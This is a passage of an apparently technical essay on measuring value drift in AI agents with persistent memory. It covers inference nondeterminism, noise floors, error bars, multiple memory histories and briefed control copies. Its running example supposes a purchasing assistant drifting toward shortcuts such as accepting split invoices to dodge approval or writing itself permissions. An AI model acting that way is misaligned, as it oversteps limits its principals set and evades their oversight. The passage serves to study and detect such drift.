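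For agents, the best evidence comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. They used three models and two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature recommended for the model. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points, and the ten scores of one agent, Qwen3-32B on the R2E-Gym scaffold, ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six combinations. The spread was somewhat larger for most of them, although ten runs are too few to establish an increase.

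There is no obvious reason why rounding would favor accepting invoices over declining them. It should therefore add noise to the difference between the treated arm and the fresh copy without biasing it, as long as the testers run both arms in random order under the same load.

Some variation that looks like rounding error comes from a change in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. In tests that ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs only because the date had changed.

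### How one token changes what an agent does

Once two replies differ by a token, the model has a different context for every later token, and the replies rarely converge again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM-42* by generating replies one request at a time, then repeating the requests on a busy server. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

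In a chat, two answers to the same prompt may differ only in wording. But an agent acts on what the model writes, so a different word can lead to a different action. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one agent at temperature zero on a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. The agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code in the first run, and to check the Django source code in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and fixed the bug.

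The two agents diverged at token 94, before either had received anything from a tool, so a changed file or a slow website can't explain the difference. Such early splits were common. For the same model and scaffold, half of the diverging pairs of runs at temperature zero had split by token 32. At the recommended temperature, half had split by token 9, so temperature zero delayed the median split by only 23 tokens.

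Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the agent's work as a loop. In round $r$, the agent has a state $S_r$, which includes its conversation, memory and tools. The model produces an output $Y_r$, the software turns it into an action $A_r$, and the action returns an observation $O_r$, such as a search result. Together these produce the next state:

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

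A changed token in $Y_r$ can thus alter everything to its right. If the agent has memory, that includes notes that outlast the session.

Suppose two identical copies of the purchasing assistant receive the same order on day 12, with the same notes. At one token, two options are nearly tied, and a rounding error leads one copy to telephone the supplier's sales desk and the other to write to the manager. The first copy saves the sales desk's suggestion to use two invoices, and the second saves the manager's request to wait a day. Their notes now differ, and any later order that brings those notes into the context can push the copies further apart.

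Fifty runs on the day-60 snapshot show how much the answers vary given its notes, but not how the notes themselves might have differed if a few near-ties had gone the other way. To measure that, testers need several treated agents that do the same work from day 1. Because near-ties can go differently each time, replaying an agent's work from an old snapshot may not reproduce its later notes, even if every incoming message is the same.

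### What the remedies cost and guarantee

Batch-invariant kernels are the most direct remedy, but they run slower because a fixed order of addition can't always make full use of the chip. In Thinking Machines Lab's first version, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% on a single GPU for a version built for SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. Across four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard modes.

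Newer designs reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes only the values that let the batch affect kernel selection. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels built into the model's own software and reports negligible overhead when generating text. Qi and colleagues keep the batch size and the padded length of each request constant, without changing the kernels. In their tests this added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching, but the guarantee holds only for that batch size and padded length.

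Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors without fixing the order of operations. Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Higher precision never removes the risk completely. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of positions where the token could change falls in proportion to the size of the error, so ten times more precision means a tenth as many changed tokens.

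Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 uses verified decoding, which lets the server generate text at full speed and checks it afterward:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch it has.
2. It recalculates them in a block of fixed size, so the order of addition is the same every time.
3. If the tokens match, it releases them. If not, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the recalculated token at that point, and resumes from there.

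Gond and colleagues' system makes output repeatable only for requests that need it. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which had to be repeatable, it produced 911 tokens per second. SGLang produced 931 in its normal mode and 415 in its deterministic mode, which slowed down all 11 requests.

These methods differ most when the hardware changes, which can happen when a study rents GPUs for each checkpoint. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia GPU at temperature zero. In ordinary BF16, 31% to 100% of the problems in each test produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. With LayerCast, the figure never exceeded 0.51%. Their own method, ReproFuse, combines FP32 with a fixed order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. It eliminated the differences in 11 of 12 tests. In the twelfth, one problem still produced different text,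 which they traced to attention.

| Remedy | Cost | Same type of GPU | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | From a few percent to several times the normal time | Identical output under any load, where the kernels cover every step | No guarantee |
| FP32 calculation, including LayerCast | About twice the time for full FP32; LayerCast saves memory | Changes are rare but possible | Changes are rare but possible |
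| FP32 with a fixed order (ReproFuse) | 1.2 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast | No differences in the tests | Identical linear layers; attention can still differ |
| Verified decoding (LLM-42) | Extra work only for the requests that need it | Identical output under any load | No guarantee |

Testers should check a deterministic mode on their own model before relying on it. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores for the next token, bit by bit, under different batches and different uses of stored calculations. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two kinds of attention software. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. In the fourth, SGLang with Triton attention, the scores for text as the model generated it matched the scores for the same text read back as a prompt in only 3 of 384 comparisons. Agents regularly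 read their own earlier replies back in this way. With Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every type of test. Many such mismatches are too small to change a token, but they show that a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical scores. Qin and colleagues' own serving program, which they support with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than SGLang's.

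Even a slow mode is practical for the probes alone, since they are only a few hundred short tasks. Testers with their own GPU can also send one request at a time, which removes the effect of batching, but they still have to check for repeatability, as the attention fault that Qi and colleagues found shows. None of this helps with a closed model, because the provider chooses the serving software. Some providers let users set a seed, the starting number for random choices, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these providers may promise repeatability only as far as possible, since their systems can change.

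### Why a repeatable answer is still only one draw

On a deterministic server with identical tools, testers can compare the outputs of the fresh copy and the wiped copy as well as their inputs. A single new answer to a fixed prompt also shows that the software, the hardware or the model has changed.

Repeatability contributes much less to the comparison between the fresh copy and the treated arm. Their prompts differ by 60 days of notes, so their answers can differ even if the server is perfectly consistent. Temperature zero also reduces each answer to whichever option is ahead, however narrowly. Suppose a single token decides whether the purchasing assistant accepts the split invoices, and consider two invented probes:

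| | Probability of accepting, fresh copy | Probability of accepting, treated arm | Change in probability | Change in the answer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 49% | 51% | 2 points | From always declining to always accepting |
| Probe B | 5% | 45% | 40 points | None |

On probe A, an irrelevant note about office chairs could cause the whole reversal just by adding text to the context. On probe B, the assistant has become far more inclined to accept, but the testers see no change in its answer. Running each probe 50 times on a deterministic server would reproduce both errors every time, so the 50 runs would amount to one observation per arm.

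The wording of a probe creates the same problem. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which models' performance changed substantially when prompts were altered in ways that don't affect their meaning, such as spacing, punctuation or capitalization. If a probe says staff need the monitors "by Friday" instead of "by tomorrow", or gives the price as $2,340 instead of $2,300, an assistant whose two possible answers were almost equally likely may switch from one to the other. A deterministic server would only repeat the answer to whichever version the testers happened to write.

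Deterministic serving removes one source of noise, so the study needs fewer runs. But if the study uses only one wording, testers can't see how much the answer depends on that wording. An undecided assistant can then give the same answer 50 times and appear certain, when variation between runs would have let testers see that it was undecided.

Testers should therefore write many versions of each probe, with different items, prices and suppliers, and give every version to both arms. They should also run the probes at the temperature the assistant uses at work, with a different seed for each run. The deterministic mode that LMSYS describes accepts a seed with each request and returns the same reply for the same prompt and seed. Testers can then measure how often the assistant accepts the invoices and still replay any run exactly. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling with error bars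 to researchers who can run each test many times, and FP32 to those who can run it only once. The number of runs a drift study needs depends on how much the fresh copy's results vary between sets of runs.

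## Measuring the noise of the reference arm

To measure how much a fresh copy's results vary by chance, testers can start two independent fresh copies on day 60 instead of one and give both the same probes as the treated arm. The two copies are identical, so any difference between their scores is noise. The typical difference between such pairs is the noise floor. Testers should count a difference between the treated arm and a fresh copy as drift only if it exceeds that floor.

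In the running example, the fresh copy takes the shortcut on 14% of probes on day 60. Suppose the testers run 200 probes once on each copy, and every probe carries the same risk. Two identical fresh copies will then differ by 5 points or more about one time in six. The treated arm is 5 points above the fresh copy, so the testers can't yet rule out chance.

To set the floor, testers need to know how widely the differences between fresh copies spread over many pairs, because a single pair may agree by luck. In this example, two copies come within a point of each other about a quarter of the time. Testers who took 1 point as the floor would mistake an ordinary 3-point fluctuation for drift.

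Kaplan (2026) measured this spread in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of drift caused by retraining. Kaplan ran every probe twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On 180 probes about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needed, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The average signed difference was 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance.

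The pairs of fresh copies have to match the real comparison in timing, hardware and number of runs, since noise shrinks as runs are added. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Running two fresh copies one after the other on a single server would leave out this variation, so testers should mix the runs of both copies with those of the treated arm.

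### Why distances between texts start above zero

A difference between two scores can be positive or negative, so the noise averages out to zero over many pairs. Some studies instead measure the distance between the texts of two replies, which can't be negative. Suppose an unchanged copy declines the split invoices in one of two wordings, each half the time, and the wordings are 0.2 apart. Two runs match half the time and are 0.2 apart the other half, so the average distance is 0.1 even though nothing has changed. More pairs give a more precise estimate of that 0.1 but don't reduce it.

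Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample several replies to an original prompt and several to an altered one. They then calculate how similar the original replies are to one another and to the altered replies. If the alteration has no effect on meaning, the two sets of similarities should look alike. A permutation test shows how large a gap chance would produce.

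For one common measure, testers can calculate exactly how much of the distance is noise. Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, this equals half the squared straight-line distance between them. Let $D_{AF}$ be the average distance between a reply from the treated arm and one from the fresh copy, and let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{FF}$ be the average distances between two independent replies from the same arm. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_F$ as the arms' average embeddings,

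$$D_{AF} = \frac{D_{AA} + D_{FF}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_A - \mu_F \rVert^2$$

The fraction is the noise floor, and the last term is the shift between the arms. To separate them, testers need both arms to answer the same probe repeatedly.

### Tallam's pilot

Tallam followed the small experiment on restored self-descriptions with a pilot that used text distances instead of a judge model. The pilot used gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten workplace security tasks and three random seeds. It had four conditions, for 240 replies in all:

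- The control had a self-description that asked the model to acknowledge uncertainty, and no memory.
- The edited condition had a description that asked for directness with few caveats, and no memory.
- The edited condition with memory added 50 short technical questions and answers, which Tallam had written in advance and which had nothing to do with the tasks.
- The restored condition kept those 50 items but went back to the original description.

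Tallam measured how far each reply was from the control reply with the same task and seed. The table shows the average embedding distance and the average reply length in characters.

| Condition | gpt-4o-mini: distance | gpt-4o-mini: length | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Claude Haiku 4.5: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited with memory | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
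| Restored with memory | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

Tallam measured how much of the change survived the restoration by dividing the restored reply's distance by the distance of the edited reply with memory. The ratio averaged 0.78 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.80 for Haiku, both well above the 0.30 threshold that Tallam had set for the lower end of the confidence interval.

Tallam compared each control reply with itself and states that this makes the control's distance zero by construction. Every other distance in the table is between two separately generated replies, so it includes noise that the zeros don't measure. The restored condition differs from the control only in its 50 memories, so Tallam compares an agent with memory to a fresh copy, but without measuring the noise floor.

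The pilot doesn't report a noise floor, meaning the average distance between two replies from the same condition, and accounting for one could change the result. With a hypothetical floor of 0.05 in every condition, subtracting it from the average distances for gpt-4o-mini would lower their ratio from 0.76 to 0.68. A floor of 0.10 would lower it to 0.51, and one above about 0.13 would bring it under 0.30.

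A second control run of 60 replies, with new seeds, would have supplied the control's part of the floor. Tallam plans a larger study with a condition that restores the description and also clears the memory, and points out that this condition's requests would be identical to the control's. With the same seed, the distance for OpenAI's model would again be zero by construction. However, the pilot may already contain the replies needed for a first estimate. It ran each condition with three seeds, so anyone with the archived texts can compare the three control replies to each task with one another, and do the same for the restored condition. That gives 30 pairs per model in each condition without new requests, though from only ten tasks.

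Tallam also warns about reply length. The pilot's other measure, edit distance, is the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. Turning a 1,580-character reply into a 575-character one takes at least 1,005 deletions, so length alone accounts for a distance of about 0.64, out of the measured 0.76. Tallam gives more weight to embedding distance, saying that length doesn't affect it. The embedding is the same size however long the reply is, but a reply about a third as long also leaves things out, which can change its meaning and therefore its embedding.

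Tallam's other main caveat is that any added text might change the replies this much, whatever its content. The larger study will test this with a condition that adds neutral filler of the same length. Tallam also notes that replies sharing a seed may not be fully independent, and widens the confidence intervals by a factor of 1.59 to allow for it. The widened intervals all stay above 0.30, but widening them doesn't correct for a floor that raises every distance.

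The reply lengths are better evidence that the memories had some effect. With the same description, gpt-4o-mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters without the memories and 575 with them. Noise can move an average length in either direction, so it doesn't systematically produce a gap, and a drop of almost two-thirds over 30 replies is hard to attribute to chance. Tallam suggests that the model picked up a terse style from the short answers in its memory. Such a change in style would be lasting, and it could raise the embedding distance without any change in what the agent favors or permits.

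### The error in a 5-point difference

For yes-or-no outcomes such as taking a shortcut, testers can calculate the noise from the rates themselves. With 200 independent probes run once per arm, the standard error of the difference between 19% and 14% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81 + 0.14 \times 0.86}{200}} \approx 0.037$$

or about 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference therefore runs from about −2 to 12 points. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point drift this reliably would take about 860 probes.

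A study that finds no difference has the same problem. If both arms had scored 14%, the testers could conclude only that any drift was probably smaller than about 6 points. Kaplan reports such a bound with every null result so readers can judge whether it is tight enough for their purpose.

Testers can also reduce the error without writing hundreds of new probes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the part that comes from the model's varying answers from the part that comes from the choice of questions. If both arms receive the same $n$ probes and run each one $K$ times, the standard error of the difference is

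$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_F^2)/K}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ measure how much each arm's answers to one probe vary between runs, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the arms varies from probe to probe. Repeating the probes reduces only the noise from the first kind of variation, because it gives no information about probes the testers didn't write.

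Pairing means subtracting the fresh copy's result from the treated arm's result on the same probe before averaging. Both arms will probably take the shortcut more often on probes where it is more tempting, and subtracting probe by probe removes this shared variation. If each arm had its own probes, one set might happen to offer more tempting shortcuts, and the testers would see a difference not caused by memory.

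The table shows the standard error in points for 200 probes per arm, assuming that $\sigma_A^2$ is 0.10, $\sigma_F^2$ is 0.08, and pairing reduces the variation between probes from 0.094 to 0.02. All four numbers are invented but consistent with the 3.7 points above.

| Runs of each probe per arm | Different probes in each arm | Same probes, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
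| 10 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Pairing helps little with a single run, because noise in the answers dominates, but it helps a lot once repeated runs have reduced that noise. With ten paired runs, the 5-point difference is more than three standard errors from zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern in real benchmarks. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together cut the standard error of a typical comparison between two models from 6 points to 1 or 2. Noise in the answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions, and repeated runs help most in that case.

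The calculation treats the 200 probes as independent, but several wordings of one scenario are not. Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six wordings each, and found that the similarity among wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

$$1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the number of wordings per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If the purchasing probes are 20 scenarios in ten wordings each, and $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 200 probes then carry as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the standard error with one run each rises from 3.7 to 6.2 points. New scenarios are therefore worth more than new wordings, although testers still need some of the latter to avoid depending on one phrasing.

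### Why one memory history is one observation

So far, every probe has gone to a single purchasing assistant with one set of notes. With extra answers and probes, we can measure this assistant's behavior more precisely, but we can't learn how assistants with different notes would behave.

That is enough for a company that only wants to know whether its own assistant has drifted. A researcher who wants to know what 60 days of memory does to purchasing assistants in general needs several memory histories, from agents that each do the work from day 1 and write their own notes. *GYROval* cites the ecologist Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to psychological experiments on language models. Repeated answers from one model aren't independent participants,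 even though they may be independent draws from that model.

Suppose the true effect of memory varies between histories with a standard deviation of 4 points. A study with one history then estimates the average effect with a standard error of at least 4 points, even with unlimited probes. With eight histories, the error from this variation falls to $4/\sqrt{8}$, or about 1.4 points.

Four points is an assumption, but Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found variation of about that size in task success in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Their agents worked through a long series of web tasks, saving lessons as they went. They tested two memory methods on 12 groups of tasks, repeating the whole learning process three times, and did three runs without memory for comparison. In 17 of the 24 comparisons, success rates varied more between runs with memory than without it. The standard deviation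 reached about 4 points in the most variable groups, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

One of their examples shows how such differences develop. A map website sometimes failed to load, so an agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for points on a sphere. When the estimate was accepted as correct, the agent saved the method. The earlier it saved the method, the more often it used it on later tasks. Whether and when an agent saved the method seemed to depend on chance.

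The sequence of events matters too. With one of the two memory methods, Ye and colleagues' agent did 1.5 points better than the agent without memory when the tasks came in their original order, roughly from easy to hard, but 4.5 points worse when they were shuffled. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) measured the two influences separately on simulated household tasks and reported a variation of 1.8 for task order and 1.1 for the model's random choices. If all eight purchasing assistants receive the same orders on the same days, their spread therefore reflects only chance, and the result may not hold for a company with a different sequence of orders.

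Some studies found less variation. *SubtleMemory* (2026) reran six memory systems on two long conversation histories, including the step that writes the memory, and scores changed by 0.85 points on average and 1.59 at most. But the conversations were fixed in advance, so an early difference couldn't change what was said later. Scores varied more in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), where agents had to use facts that had since been updated. One agent, using a memory that retrieves notes by similarity, succeeded on 45%, 90% and 75% of tasks in three runs that differed only in their seed. These studies measured task performance, so researchers who study values will need to run a few pilot histories to learn how much the effect varies.

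### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose testers follow $H$ histories and run each of $n$ probes $K$ times on every one. The fresh copy has no history, so if all the agents are tested together, one set of fresh runs can serve as the reference for all of them. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation between histories and $K_F$ the number of fresh runs per probe. The squared standard error of the average contrast is then approximately

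$$\frac{\tau^2}{H} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{HnK} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{nK_F}$$

Using more histories reduces the first term, and using more probes reduces the second. Repeating the answers affects only the last two terms. The table compares ways of allocating 1,600 runs to the treated agents and another 1,600 to fresh copies, with $\tau$ set to 4 points and the other values unchanged.

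| Histories | Probes | Runs of each probe per history | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 200 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 200 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 100 | 1 | 2.0 |

With a single history, writing 1,400 more probes improves the result by only 0.1 points. Moving the repeats to new histories cuts the error by half.

A new history costs much more than a probe run, because an agent has to do 60 days of work, real or simulated. If one history costs as much as $c$ probe runs, the most efficient number of probe runs per history is about

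$$\sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\tau^2}}$$

With $c$ at 1,000, the best number of runs is about 250, slightly more than one for each of the 200 probes. If a history cost 16 times as much, the best number would rise only fourfold, to 1,000, which is five for each probe. So the low cost of probe runs is a poor reason to study only one agent for a long time, unless histories cost far more than this or hardly differ from one another.

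Using very few histories widens the confidence interval further, because the testers must also estimate $\tau$ from them. When they calculate the standard error from the spread among histories, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on either side of the estimate with eight histories and 4.3 with three. With one history, they can't estimate the spread at all.

### Noise in short and long contexts

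Comparing two fresh copies measures how much answers vary when the context is short. The treated arm has 60 days of notes in its context, so its answers may vary more or less. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, sampled one model's replies to a question 200 times with and without a long description of the agent's identity. The replies began in 55 different ways with the description and all began the same way without it. Measuring the noise floor only on the bare model's openings would have given zero, and ordinary variation in the replies with the description would have looked like an effect.

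Even when context lengths are the same, noise depends on how often the model gives the desired answer, because yes-or-no answers vary most when both are about equally likely. With Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and between about 6.5 and 11 points for models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time.

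Testers should therefore also compare the treated arm with itself, using two independent sets of runs on the same memory snapshot. In the formula for embedding distance, the noise floor is the average of the distances within each arm. If the fresh copy's replies are on average 0.02 apart and the treated arm's are 0.20 apart, the floor is 0.11. Testers who measured only the fresh copy would set the floor at 0.02 and mistake 0.09 of noise for drift.

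A fresh copy padded to the same length as the treated arm helps show whether length alone explains a change in noise or in the average answer. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such padding when testing whether models lose their usual assistant manner after long coding sessions. It gave the same probes to snapshots from several points in a session and to the model after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler, so length alone couldn't explain the change. But shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the change came from coding sessions in general, not from that agent's particular history.

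The padding has to be varied. Tanner at first reported that an agent's answers changed as its context grew, but had filled the context by repeating one bureaucratic text. With diverse padding, the change was no longer measurable at up to 150,000 tokens.

With enough runs, a test will also detect differences that nobody would call drift. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, warn that a standard test can find a significant difference between two prompts with the same meaning. Two sets of purchasing notes about different office chairs might also produce a significant difference. Testers can measure the effect of such irrelevant notes by giving two fresh copies different sets, each as long as the treated arm's notes, and comparing the copies' scores. If the treated arm differs from these copies no more than they differ from each other, its notes have had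 no more effect than irrelevant ones would.

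## Task knowledge that the fresh copy lacks

The difference between the arms can be far above the noise floor even when the agents have the same values, because one of them knows more. After 60 days, the purchasing assistant's notes contain facts about suppliers, products and company rules that the fresh copy has never received, and these facts can change how the assistant acts.

Suppose the task in a probe is to order chairs. The cheapest supplier charges $1,500, which is $180 less than the next one. The fresh copy orders from the cheapest supplier, while the assistant in the treated arm pays the extra $180 to order from the next one. The assistant may have become more cautious, or it may have notes recording that the cheapest supplier committed fraud by taking payment for desks it never delivered.

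A simple model shows why the choice alone can't settle the matter. Let $p$ be the probability that the chairs never arrive, and $w$ the weight the agent gives to a lost dollar compared with a saved one. The agent picks the cheapest supplier if

$$180 > w \times p \times 1500$$

The values below are invented.

| | $p$ | $w$ | Weighted loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | 1% | 1 | $15 | Cheapest supplier |
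| Agent that knows about the fraud | 30% | 1 | $450 | Next supplier |
| Agent with changed priorities | 1% | 15 | $225 | Next supplier |

Only the agent with changed priorities has drifted, but the agent that knows about the fraud makes the same choice.

If the testers tell a fresh copy about the fraud and it also avoids the supplier, knowledge of the fraud is enough to explain what the treated arm did. The assistant's priorities may still have changed, because when $p$ is 30%, an agent avoids the supplier whether or not its priorities have changed. The testers therefore also need a probe with a supplier unknown to both arms. For that supplier, $p$ is 1% in both arms, and only an agent with changed priorities pays the extra $180.

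Knowledge can also make the assistant seem less careful. If the manager has waived approval for monitor orders up to $3,000 this quarter, and only the treated arm has this in its notes, it places a $2,300 order immediately while the fresh copy asks first, because each follows the rules as it knows them.

### Facts, permissions, skills and priorities

A briefed copy is a fresh copy that receives the facts of the task but not the agent's history. To write the brief, testers have to separate the task facts in the agent's notes from the history.

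| Type of note | Example | Include it in the brief? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A supplier took payment for desks it never delivered | Yes |
| Permission | Monitor orders up to $3,000 need no approval this quarter | Yes, if the manager really gave it |
| Skill | The supplier's order form works only with a delivery code | Yes, if the probes depend on it |
| Priority | Speed matters more than waiting for approval | No |

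Skills belong in the table because a lack of skill can look like a difference in values. A copy that doesn't know about the delivery code may give up on the order form and call the supplier, which a grader could count as a shortcut.

It is safer to classify a note by where its information came from than by its wording. "Split large orders to avoid delays" reads like a skill, but it works as a permission that the assistant wrote for itself. Testers can check each item against something outside the agent, such as the manager's message or a bank record, and leave out whatever they can't confirm. If the assistant worked out that one supplier usually delivers late, the testers can look up the delivery dates and include the fact if it is true.

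Benchmarks for memory systems already distinguish proper from improper use of memory. *PersistBench* (2026) scores helpful use separately from two failures: letting a memory influence an unrelated subject, and agreeing with the user because of a stored opinion. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses MemSyco-Bench, which also tests whether a stored claim overrides evidence in front of the model and whether the model applies a preference when it should. It puts the same questions to a model without memory. An agent that ignored its memory would never misuse a preference, but would always fail to apply one when it should. Purchasing probes therefore need both cases where the assistant should act on its notes and cases where it shouldn't.

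### Total and remaining effects

Let $A$, $B$ and $F$ be the shortcut rates of the treated arm, the briefed copy and the fresh copy on the same day. Then

$$A - F = (B - F) + (A - B)$$

The left side is the total effect of memory. $B - F$ is the effect of the facts in the brief, and $A - B$ is the effect that remains once both arms have those facts.

In the running example, the treated arm takes the shortcut on 19% of probes and the fresh copy on 14%. Suppose the briefed copy does so on 16%. In percentage points,

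$$19 - 14 = (16 - 14) + (19 - 16) = 2 + 3$$

so knowledge accounts for 2 of the 5 points and 3 remain. The remaining effect is smaller than the total but has about the same noise. With 200 probes and ten paired runs of each, the standard error was about 1.4 points. If it is the same here, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points.

Knowledge can also hide drift. News of a fraud might make any agent more careful, lowering the briefed copy's shortcut rate to 9%. If the treated arm and the fresh copy both stay at 14%, the total effect is zero, but the treated arm's rate is 5 points higher than that of the briefed copy, which has the same facts and no history.

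The change can be split between knowledge and everything else in more than one way, because facts may matter more in combination with other notes. A note saying that delays upset the team may lead to a shortcut only if the assistant also knows which suppliers accept split invoices. Testers can check this by deleting the facts from a copy of the day-60 snapshot. Suppose the rate then falls from 19% to 15%. The other notes raise the rate by 1 point without the facts (from 14% to 15%) and by 3 points with them (from 16% to 19%), so the 3-point figure applies only to an assistant that has the facts.

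A company needs the total effect if it wants to know how many more shortcuts its assistant takes because of memory, since a shortcut does the same harm whatever its cause. The remaining effect measures value drift more closely, though it also includes any skills, mistaken beliefs or differences in wording that the brief didn't cover.

### Ways of supplying the facts

People can write the brief from emails, contracts and order records. This gives testers the most control over its contents, but the writers may overlook facts or phrase them in a way that favors one answer. They should finish the brief before anyone sees the probe results, so that they can't adjust it until the difference disappears.

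A brief also delivers in one message what the assistant learned over 60 days, and this difference in delivery can affect performance even when the information is the same. Laban and Hayashi tested this effect on 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They used 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each instruction into small pieces. A model received either the original instruction, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, or the pieces over several turns from a simulated user who revealed at most one per turn.

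Average performance was 39% lower over several turns than with the original instruction. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. The three small models with the largest drops on the list kept 86% to 92%, which is a reason to test several wordings of a brief when the agent runs on a small model.

The models' consistency fell more than their capability. Their best runs were only 16% worse over several turns, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They often proposed a complete solution before they had all the information, then relied on it too heavily as more arrived.

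Laban and Hayashi tested two models on four of the tasks with an added final message that repeated everything the user had said. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One bulleted message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Over several turns, then repeated in full | 66.5 | 76.6 |

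After the repetition, GPT-4o had the same facts in one message as it did with the bulleted list, but it scored 14 points lower because the earlier conversation was still in its context. A treated arm could likewise do worse than a briefed copy with identical facts, even if its priorities haven't changed. The risk is greatest if the testers continue an old conversation. It is smaller in a new session, where the assistant reads its notes together, much like the bulleted list, but those notes can still include a wrong conclusion that the assistant drew from partial information.

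Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's own earlier replies contribute. They first confirmed that the loss persists in newer models, ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages unchanged but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged."

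The average score rose by only 0.027, but the replacement had large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Li and colleagues also repeated the neutral word until the replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter context didn't explain the gain.

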